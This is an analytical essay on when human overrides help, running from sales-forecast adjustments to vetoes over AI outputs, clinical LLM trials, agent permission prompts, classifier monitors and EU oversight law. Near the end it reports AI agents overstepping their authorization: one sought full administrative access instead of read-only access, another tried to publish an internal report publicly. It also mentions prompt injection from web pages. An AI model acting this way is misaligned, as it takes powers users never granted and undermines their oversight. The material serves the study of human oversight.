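Planners sometimes have private information, and a cap can then make the forecast worse. In the demand-planning records, large adjustments were in the right direction more often than small ones, but a tight cap restricts large adjustments most. If a customer who takes 400 of the 600 units in the baseline cancels, a 10% cap lets the planner lower the forecast only to 540. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information the algorithm lacks. A company could cap routine adjustments and lift the cap for facts that someone else has confirmed, but none of these experiments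 tested that combination.

### Checking increases

Planners' increases do more harm than their reductions, so a company with limited time for review should check increases first. Large increases were usually in the right direction but often too big, so when a planner raises a forecast for a promotion, the reviewer should check how much similar promotions added to sales as well as whether the promotion is real.

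Late upward adjustments to forecasts may deserve particular attention. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study by Broeke and others in which adjustments became larger and more positive as the time of sale approached but did not consistently improve accuracy.

Review costs money too. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019) measures the return on people's time by how much their intervention reduces the cost of a forecast. Companies update short-range forecasts often, which leaves people less time to improve each one and less to gain from doing so. If someone paid £30 an hour spends ten minutes on each review, a review has to save at least £5 in unsold stock or lost sales on average to cover its cost.

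Software could decide which forecasts to send to a reviewer. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite research by Tan and colleagues that derives a rule for doing this when human effort is limited and applies it to AI-assisted peer review. Such a rule relies on facts the software has, so it can miss an exception that only a person knows about.

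### Averaging the model and the manager

A company can also let the manager forecast freely, then use a formula to combine that forecast with the model's. Blattberg and Hoch tested this in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager* (1990). In all five business situations they studied, a combination beat both the model and the manager. It explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a relative gain of 16%, which implies an increase from roughly 56% to 65%.

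Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model forecasts 600, the manager forecasts 700, and sales are 640. The errors are 40 and −60, but the average forecast of 650 has an error of only −10. In general, if e is the model's error and m is the manager's,

((e + m)/2)² = (e² + m²)/2 − ((e − m)/2)².

The squared error of the average forecast is therefore the average of the two squared errors, minus an amount that grows with the distance between the two forecasts. In the example, that squared error is 2,600 − 2,500 = 100.

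The average of the model's and the manager's forecasts can be less accurate than one of them. If the model forecasts 600, the manager forecasts 620 and sales are 700, the average is worse than the manager's forecast. Over many forecasts, the accuracy of the average depends on how large the two sets of errors are and how closely they move together. If the errors are uncorrelated, the mean squared error of the average is a quarter of the sum of the two mean squared errors. The average then beats the model as long as the manager's mean squared error is less than three times the model's, so even a much less accurate manager can be worth including.

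Averaging helps less when the two forecasts have similar errors. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the mean squared error if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10% if the correlation is 0.8. A manager who starts from the software's number will probably share many of its errors. Collecting the manager's forecast before showing the baseline may therefore help, although the manager would have to make a complete forecast for every product.

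*Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* examines why averaging works even though experts' sales forecasts tend to be biased. The paper splits an expert's forecast into a part that an equation can predict and a part based on unobserved intuition. Averaging with an unbiased model's forecasts halves the expert's bias, so if the expert is 40 units too high on average, the combined forecasts are 20 units too high. Subtracting the expert's usual bias before averaging would work even better.

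Equal weights aren't always best. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* uses a large database to test whether an expert's characteristics and behavior predict how much weight the expert's forecasts should get. Forecasts deserved more weight if they came from experts who were more experienced or who departed only modestly from the model. The best weights were closer to 50–50 where sales more often fell between the model's forecast and the expert's.

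### Where a fixed weight fails

Giving a manager's forecast a fixed weight works well in ordinary cases but badly in broken-leg cases. If the equation puts the probability that Professor X will go out at .90 and his doctor puts it at zero, averaging the two gives .45, although he will plainly stay at home. The formula has the same flaw as naïve advice weighting.

Using different weights for different kinds of adjustment avoids this. Suppose a planner makes 100 adjustments of the same size. Five rest on confirmed facts, and b, the fraction of an adjustment that turns out to be warranted, is 1. The other 95 are hunches with a b of 0.2. The pooled b is

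0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24.

Multiplying every adjustment by the best factor, b, reduces the mean squared error by b² times the mean squared adjustment. With the single factor of 0.24, the reduction is about 0.058 times the mean squared adjustment. With separate factors, it is 0.05 × 1² + 0.95 × 0.2² = 0.088 times, about 50% more. The five confirmed facts account for more of this reduction than the 95 hunches.

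The company has to know which adjustments rest on confirmed facts, so recorded reasons are useful here too. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah offer a statistical way to be selective, using human judgment to separate cases the algorithm can't distinguish.

Combining people with AI doesn't guarantee better results. Guo and Spiess cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Blattberg and Hoch's managers had an advantage because a formula combined the forecasts, which kept the weighting consistent from case to case.

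### Asking only for what the model lacks

A planner's new forecast mixes private information with the planner's own reading of the sales history, which the software can usually read more consistently. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong try to separate the two in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021). They ask people how much the algorithm should change its prediction to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use, rather than asking for a forecast. They call the answer the private information adjustment and give it to the algorithm as an input.

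The question Ibrahim and colleagues ask produces more accurate predictions if people handle information with some random error, but makes no difference for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Its advantage grows with people's error in using information the algorithm already has, and shrinks with their error in using private information. The researchers proved these results in simplified models and found support in experiments with students and online workers.

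For example, suppose private facts move sales up or down with a standard deviation of 30 units, so ignoring them adds 30² = 900 to the mean squared error. A planner's estimate of their effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If she forecasts total sales, her reading of the sales history adds a separate random error with a standard deviation of 40. If someone then subtracts the algorithm's forecast from hers, the difference still contains that second error.

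If V is the variance of the private effect and N is the variance of the random error in her answer, the best use of that answer leaves an error of VN/(V + N).

| Question | Random error in the answer (N) | Mean squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| How much should the algorithm change its forecast? | 10² = 100 | 90 |
| What will sales be? | 10² + 40² = 1,700 | 588 |

If she judges her private facts poorly, with a standard deviation of 60 instead of 10, the figures become 720 and 767, and asking the narrower question helps very little.

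This result seems to conflict with Goodwin's, since entering adjustments instead of new forecasts was the least successful of his three methods. But a person who enters an adjustment may still be reacting to the graph. Ibrahim and colleagues ask specifically about information the algorithm doesn't use, and they use the answer as an input instead of as the final forecast. Planners also need to know what the algorithm already includes, as in the advice-weighting experiments.

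Software can also help people notice that something is unusual. Guo and Spiess study programs that choose a few facts about each case to show a person who doesn't have time to look at everything. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced the loss by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 facts, because some of the extra facts misled more than they helped. The simulation used idealized decision makers, so it doesn't establish that real planners would benefit. But a planner might well learn more from an alert that a regular customer hasn't ordered this month than from seeing the same five charts every time.

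Sun and colleagues instead used warehouse software that predicts when workers will deviate from its instructions. If packers regularly swap the suggested box for a larger one when an order contains awkwardly shaped items, the software can suggest the larger box from the start, so workers don't have to report the problem each time. This approach is less suitable when the deviations are mistakes, because software that accurately predicts people's errors could copy them.

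### Turning recurring exceptions into variables

Promotions are an exception only if the model leaves them out. A company that runs them every month has a record of how they affect sales, so it can include them in the model. The planner then needs to supply only the date and type of promotion.

The company doesn't need many past promotions for this to work. Suppose promotions raise sales by β units, and random variation in sales has a standard deviation of σ. Leaving promotions out adds β² to the mean squared error in a promotion month. Estimating their effect from n past promotions adds about σ²/n instead, if the effect is always the same and the normal level of sales is well known. Including them is therefore better when

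n > σ²/β².

If promotions add 30 units and random variation has a standard deviation of 60, the company needs more than four past promotions for an estimate of their effect to improve its forecasts. With 16, the added squared error falls from 900 to 225. A single product may take years to have that many promotions, but a company can pool data from similar products. Promotions also vary in strength, so a good model should include details such as the size of the discount.

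The same condition shows why people remain useful for rare, large exceptions. If an event changes sales by 400 units, even one previous case is enough for a useful estimate. If there is no previous case, someone has to rely on common sense, as with the broken leg.

Fahimnia and colleagues describe a promotion model, proposed by Trapero and others in 2015, that was more accurate than both the experts and traditional statistical forecasts. It used principal component analysis, which compresses many overlapping variables into a few, and pooled data so that it could forecast products with little promotional history. In the Sydney experiment, the average effect of similar past promotions had a correlation of 0.74 with the effect of the next one. A formula could have used that average every time, but when the students could adjust freely, they left about a quarter of promotion months unadjusted.

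Better models can help people who still make the final forecast. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, De Baets and Harvey gave participants optimal statistical forecasts that already included promotions. This almost eliminated bias and cut random error by 20%.

It can also cause a new mistake. Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes found that forecasters working with promotion models often misinterpreted the information and made excessive adjustments. A planner who has always added 100 units for a promotion may keep doing so after the software starts adding them itself, which counts the promotion twice. The screen should show the parts of the forecast separately, such as "normal sales 600, promotion +80", so the planner can see that the total already includes the promotion.

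### Language models that read the notes

Many relevant facts never reach a statistical model because they are in emails, meeting notes or news reports. A large language model can read these and pass the facts to the forecasting software. The Context is Key benchmark tests this kind of forecasting by pairing each numerical series with text containing information needed to predict it.

Some systems, such as the one in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, give a language model the planner's whole job. A company could hold its planners to much the same rules as that agent by requiring them to choose a reason for each override from a permitted list and attach a document.

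Another approach is to ask a language model only for what the existing forecast lacks. Guo and Spiess mention 2026 research by Guo and others, who trained a language model to pick out the information in a supervisor's context that complements another system's recommendation. This resembles what Ibrahim and colleagues asked of people.

Language models can make some of the same mistakes as planners, such as adjusting forecasts in the wrong direction, as in *JudgeCast*. They can also count an event twice if nobody tells them what the baseline includes. They may also act on rumors. In the Sydney experiment, managers' speculation was of little use, but students adjusted in about half of the months in which they saw it. A language model reading the same messages would have to distinguish "I've a gut feeling" from "the customer has signed".

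Language models can also introduce facts that aren't in the source. Guo and Spiess warn that there is generally no guarantee that a generated summary is entirely factual. They prefer to let the model choose which existing facts to display, because those facts stay correct even if the choice is poor. A forecasting system could apply this by requiring the model to quote the sentence that mentions a promotion and give its date, while a formula estimates the effect from past promotions.

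False alarms matter even if the language model reads the notes accurately. Suppose 1,000 products have notes, and 20 of the notes contain a real exception. The model finds 18 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, or about 20. Fewer than half of its flags are then correct, so adjusting every flagged forecast automatically could easily do more harm than good. But a planner who spends two minutes on each note would need about 76 minutes to check the flagged ones, compared with about 33 hours to read all 1,000.

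Tests on past data can make these systems look better than they are. A language model's training data may include the outcome of an event, so its "forecast" may be partly recalled from that data. A fair test uses events that happened after the training data ended and compares the system with a numerical model that already includes the promotion calendar.

### What still reaches a person first

Even with good software, some facts reach a person before they reach any database. A customer phones to cancel an order, a driver sees that a competitor's shelves are empty, or a manager decides to withdraw a product but hasn't announced it. In medicine, a doctor may notice something in the examination room that never gets into the record. Often people just get the information sooner, as with weather forecasters' radar images. Other knowledge is hard to write down, so asking for a specific missing fact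 may not capture it.

An override based on early news should also expire once the model's own forecast reflects that news. After the cancelled order for 400 of 600 units, the planner correctly subtracts 400 for the first month, and sales are 200. If the software uses exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 on the latest month, it lowers its own forecast to 480 for the second month and 396 for the third, so the right adjustments are −280 and −196. If the planner keeps subtracting 400, the forecasts for those months are 80 and −4. It would be simpler to enter the cancellation once and reset the baseline to 200.

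## What follows for human vetoes over AI outputs?

When an AI system is already better than a person at a task, letting that person block its outputs is unlikely to make it more accurate on average. A veto can still be worth having because it may stop rare errors that do far more harm than a needless block, and because it may keep a person answerable for what the system does. Each of these three purposes requires different evidence, and a veto that serves one can fail at the others.

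### What each purpose requires

To find out whether a veto raises accuracy, a company has to compare the share of correct decisions with and without it. If the veto is meant to stop rare, serious errors, that share is a poor measure of its value. The company needs to know how many harmful outputs the reviewer catches and how much harm they would have done, then compare this with the harm from outputs she blocks needlessly and the time she spends reviewing.

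Whether reviewers can fairly answer for decisions depends mainly on whether they have the time and freedom to disagree. Suppose a benefits office gives clerks 20 seconds to approve each of its software's refusals and reprimands anyone who slows the queue. A clerk can't fairly answer for the decisions she signs, even if 99% are correct. To judge whether she can, an auditor would learn more from the time she spent on each case, and from what happened to clerks who overruled the software, than from the error rate. A veto also isn't the only way to keep someone answerable, since the manager who chose the software can answer for its results without seeing individual cases.

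### A reviewer whose flags are usually wrong

Suppose a harmful output does 500 times as much harm as a needless block, and only 5% of a reviewer's flags are right. If she blocks everything she flags, each flag prevents 0.05 × 500 = 25 units of harm on average and causes 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units. Her flags are therefore worth having, and would be even if only one in 400 were right. But they lower accuracy, because 95 of every 100 turn a correct decision into an error.

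This calculation leaves out the reviewer's time and the harmful outputs she never flags. In the invented case below, the system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer flags 100 outputs, including five of the 10 harmful ones. A harmful output costs £5,000 and a needless block £10. She earns £30 an hour and spends two minutes on each output.

| | No veto | Veto |
|---|---|---|
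| Harmful outputs let through | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless outputs blocked | 0 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Cost of harm | £50,000 | £25,000 |
| Cost of needless blocks | £0 | £950 |
| Cost of review | £0 | £10,000 |
| Total cost | £50,000 | £35,950 |

The veto saves £14,050, although it leads to ten times as many wrong decisions. Review time matters far more than the needless blocks. If the reviewer spent five minutes on each output, review would cost £25,000 and the company would be £950 worse off than without her.

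A safer system can also make her review a waste of money. If only one output in 10,000 were harmful and she still caught half of the harmful ones, she would prevent £2,500 of harm on average, but her time would still cost £10,000. The company should then have her check only the kinds of output most likely to do serious damage.

The largest remaining cost is the £25,000 from the five harmful outputs she missed, and the company can't detect it from her record of flags. Checking 200 of the 9,900 outputs she let through would give only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five. Planting known errors in her queue is much cheaper. If she caught about half of 100 planted errors, the company would know her catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points.

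### When a person and an AI system do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned in the last section, covers 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all of them tested systems much weaker than today's. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a person with a veto does.

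On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers become less able to judge when to veto its outputs as the system becomes better than them at the task.

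The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, human-AI combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did 0.19 better, although this gain could easily be due to chance. Approving or blocking an output is a choice between fixed options, so the first figure is probably the better guide to vetoes.

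Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. A reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, links this to a lack of feedback. In most of the experiments, participants never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Where they did, results were tentatively better, and explanations were associated with gains instead of losses. Nobody assigned feedback at random across these studies, so other differences between them may be responsible. Still, a reviewer who never learns what became of the outputs she blocked or approved has little chance to improve.

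### Doctors working with language models

Trials with large language models mostly repeat the pattern in medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, not significantly different from the 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it.

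Later trials found larger benefits for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with the AI's help, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows which advice doctors turned down. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology first answered multiple-choice questions with known answers on their own. They then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a system in which a language model searches textbooks, guidelines and case reports, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

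The published counts make it possible to work out how CORA would have done by itself:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%, so doctors who always accepted its answer would have been right more often than the doctors in the study. In 219 cases, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both. The doctors rejected CORA's answer in 92 of these cases and were right to do so in 31, about a third.

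When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source supported CORA's answer, so the sources may not have caused the difference.

When no source seemed to support CORA's answer, a closer look was justified, but rejecting the answer on that ground alone would have lowered accuracy. In such disagreements where one of the two was right, CORA was right 50 times and the doctor 25 times. The doctors had only a written question and no patient to examine, so they had little chance to find the equivalent of a broken leg.

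### Errors that a veto can't repair

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested advice on real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. In their randomized study, 101 American doctors wrote management plans with or without AI. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4, a 2026 language model, wrote better plans than those using conventional resources, but worse plans than many AI systems produced alone. Doctors often left out useful recommendations the model had made.

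Wu and colleagues also found that the AI systems made at least one error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. A veto is badly suited to omissions because blocking a plan doesn't add the missing test. The reviewer has to notice that the test is missing and add it, which is closer to adjusting the plan than vetoing it.

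A needless block can also do harm. Wu and colleagues calculated that taking no action had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than under any of the AI systems. If a hospital's reviewers blocked doubtful plans and left patients untreated, the vetoes could do more damage than the AI's errors. The 500-to-1 ratio in the invented example would be quite wrong in that hospital.

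### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

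Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the apparent AI suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even the most experienced group followed many wrong suggestions. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so these figures show how people respond to apparent AI advice and are not an error rate for hospitals.

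People also defer more when an answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews evidence of this and describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they had been without help.

The effect doesn't always appear in ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a chatbot interviewed some patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared specialists' notes from visits with and without the chatbot and could not tell them apart, so the doctors evidently weren't copying what the chatbot wrote. But they may have paid little attention to it, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had given a wrong diagnosis.

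People with automation bias accept too many outputs, while demand planners change too many forecasts. The planners are in a different position because they regularly see the software's mistakes and have their own opinions about sales. Someone who approves a long series of harmless outputs learns that looking closely is a waste of time. One person can also make both mistakes. Doctors in the CORA study failed to adopt 61 correct answers from CORA when their own were wrong, and gave up 17 correct answers of their own when CORA was wrong.

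### Approving what agents propose

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer or editing files. Many agents ask for permission before certain steps, so their users make dozens of veto decisions a day. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), these decisions require users to judge each step as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and anticipate side effects.

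Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. So Anthropic had an outside firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

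Anthropic calls this habit approval fatigue in an earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Its alternative is a classifier, a second AI system that checks each command and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

Anthropic had a reason to publish these results, since it sells the product and used them to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, but judging the classifier also requires knowing how many harmless commands it would have blocked. Similarly, judging the formula required knowing more than the mistakes clinicians remembered.

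The figures still allow a rough estimate of the value of users' vetoes. If people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and about 3% of all others, they are around 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. That ratio is far too low for their refusals to improve accuracy when nearly all commands are safe. But if the harm from a dangerous command is 500 times as bad as a needless refusal, their refusals do more good than harm when at least one command in about 2,300 is dangerous. This estimate mixes rates from users and testers, and ignores the time people spend answering the other requests.

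Users look harder at plans for the whole task than at individual requests, rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of requests. Some of these rejections will reflect changes of mind or taste. But users know what they wanted, which the agent may have misunderstood, so they can judge a plan using information the agent may lack. They may have no such information about whether a particular command will delete the wrong files.

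More effort doesn't guarantee better checks either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people who oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A company therefore can't judge how well an output was checked by how hard its reviewers worked or how confident they are.

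Users seem to change how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Stepping in when the work goes wrong, instead of reading every request, could be a sensible use of attention, but it only protects against harm that users can notice in time.

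### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in education, asylum and criminal justice, as well as some built into regulated products. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a system, called the provider, must enable the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

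- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its outputs correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

For systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and asylum.

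None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

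Article 14 of the AI Act makes overrides possible but doesn't require them to be good, and it warns only about accepting too many outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers probably have others, including algorithm aversion. The records of clinicians, recruiters and bail judges suggest that the Act should also warn about overriding too often.

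Laux and Ruschemeier identify two further problems. Providers must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the organizations that use the systems (deployers), where managers decide how much time and training people get. Regulators would also struggle to prove that an overseer was biased, because for many decisions nobody can establish what the right answer was.

### Do such rules assume an ability people lack?

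In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They accept bad advice, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Second, as a result, the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

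Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

One reply is that the European rule requires more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, without whom no decision can go ahead, from a person on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. The paper places Article 14 in the second group and stresses that the oversight must be effective. On this reading, an office whose staff approve everything is breaking the law. But the Act does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch, and the paper acknowledges that such thresholds are hard to set.

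Another reply is that people's ability to oversee AI depends on how an organization sets up the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats effective oversight as designing the technology, tasks and organization together, then evaluating the result. The coding figures give this some support, since users of the same product reject plans far more often than commands, but the figures don't show whether users reject the right plans.

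Green's evidence also bears more directly on some purposes of a veto than others. Overrides that lower average accuracy could still prevent rare disasters, as in the invented example. However, people who let through 86% of clearly dangerous commands don't offer much protection against disasters. His objection is strongest for answerability, because it is unfair to blame someone who had no real chance to refuse, even if accuracy improves.

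Green considers it an open empirical question whether better forms of oversight exist. His critics also want oversight to be effective, so much of the disagreement is about who has to prove that it is. It seems reasonable to put that burden on whoever relies on the overseer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests of compliance. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button, but would need a test with planted errors to find out whether anyone presses it in time.

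### How far the forecasting record carries over

As models improve, people need stronger grounds to override them, whether the output is a diagnosis, a line of code or a sales forecast. This is the main reason to apply the forecasting record to AI. The medical trials suggest that the need for stronger grounds already matters, since language models alone often do better than doctors who are free to ignore their output. Current systems can also read far more of the notes and records that once gave people an advantage.

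Unlike a sales forecast, which is a single number, many AI outputs have parts that can be good or bad separately. A 30-page contract can be excellent except for one clause. Rating the whole contract right or wrong loses most of the information about its quality, and vetoing it discards the good clauses along with the bad one. For such outputs, a correction is usually better than a veto, and the reviewer's skill is hard to express as a share of errors caught.

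AI errors may also occur together. Suppose 1,000 offices use the same model, and each gets one answer with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about ten offices get a wrong answer. If all the errors come from one flaw that has a 1% chance of existing, usually no office gets a wrong answer, but occasionally all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by an accuracy score.

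Shared errors make even a weak reviewer useful, provided she can stop the whole system. If she has a 13.6% chance of noticing the flaw each time she sees it, the chance that she misses it 20 times in a row is

(1 − 0.136)²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The reviewer therefore has about a 95% chance of stopping the system within 20 outputs, assuming each look is independent. But someone who finds the first wrong answer convincing will probably find the next one convincing too, so reviewers with different training would help more than one reviewer looking repeatedly.

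Some harmful outputs may not be mistakes in the way forecast errors are. An agent might follow instructions that an attacker has hidden on a web page, or pursue a goal its user never gave it. A record of good performance is then weaker evidence about the next output, because the conditions that produce the harm may not have occurred before. This weakens the argument for deferring to the system, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at spotting the problem.

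Finally, planners learn what customers bought, but an AI output may never be scored. A veto makes this worse because the blocked action never happens. This is the selective labels problem again, and randomly assigning reviewers can't fully solve it if nobody can observe the outcome even for approved outputs. A software company could get around this by running a sample of blocked commands in a disposable copy of its system to see what they would have done, but no such test is possible for a refused asylum claim.

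These differences mostly weaken the argument that people should leave a good model alone. They are poor evidence that people's vetoes are well chosen, because someone reviewing open-ended, unscored outputs has even less chance to learn than a planner does.

### Grounds as clear as a broken leg

Meehl wanted an exception to rest on a fact that others can confirm, with a near-certain link to the outcome and no doubtful theory in between. An action the user didn't authorize comes close to meeting this standard. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Anyone can compare the request with the role's permissions without a theory of why the agent chose that role.

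In another case, the user asked for an internal copy of a report. When the upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which again clearly exceeded the request.

The parallel with the broken leg isn't exact, because an unauthorized action may turn out to be harmless. For example, the administrative role might have been used only to read the billing records. The veto is justified because the user never agreed to the action, whatever its result would have been. Lack of agreement is an especially suitable ground for vetoes meant to keep a person answerable, since people can't answer for powers they didn't knowingly grant.

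Some other grounds for a veto are nearly as clear. A doctor can block a prescription for a drug if the patient's record lists a serious allergy to it. A lawyer can block a brief that cites a case no court ever decided. An engineer can block a command that would permanently delete the only copy of a database. A colleague could check any of these facts in minutes and would almost certainly agree with the veto.

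A reviewer has much weaker grounds for a veto when an output looks odd, differs from what the reviewer would have written or, according to the CORA study, lacks a citation. These grounds may still justify a pause when an error would be very serious, as flags that were right 5% of the time did in the invented example. During the pause, someone can look for a fact that settles the matter, using the procedures that help planners separate new information from impressions. If nobody finds one and the system has a good record, the output should normally go ahead.

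Once an organization can state a clear ground for a veto in advance, software can often check it more reliably than a tired person. In both of Anthropic's cases, the classifier stopped the agent before any user had to notice the problem. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Such rules are Meehl's stop items, and they free people from approving thousands of routine steps.

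The findings against judgmental overrides don't cover cases where a person knows a relevant fact that nobody has told the software. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old project folders, and it proposes 40. All of them fall within the request, she has permission to delete them, and nobody has opened any of them for a year. But she knows that a colleague on leave will need one of them next week. She can veto that deletion with confidence and let the other 39 go ahead.
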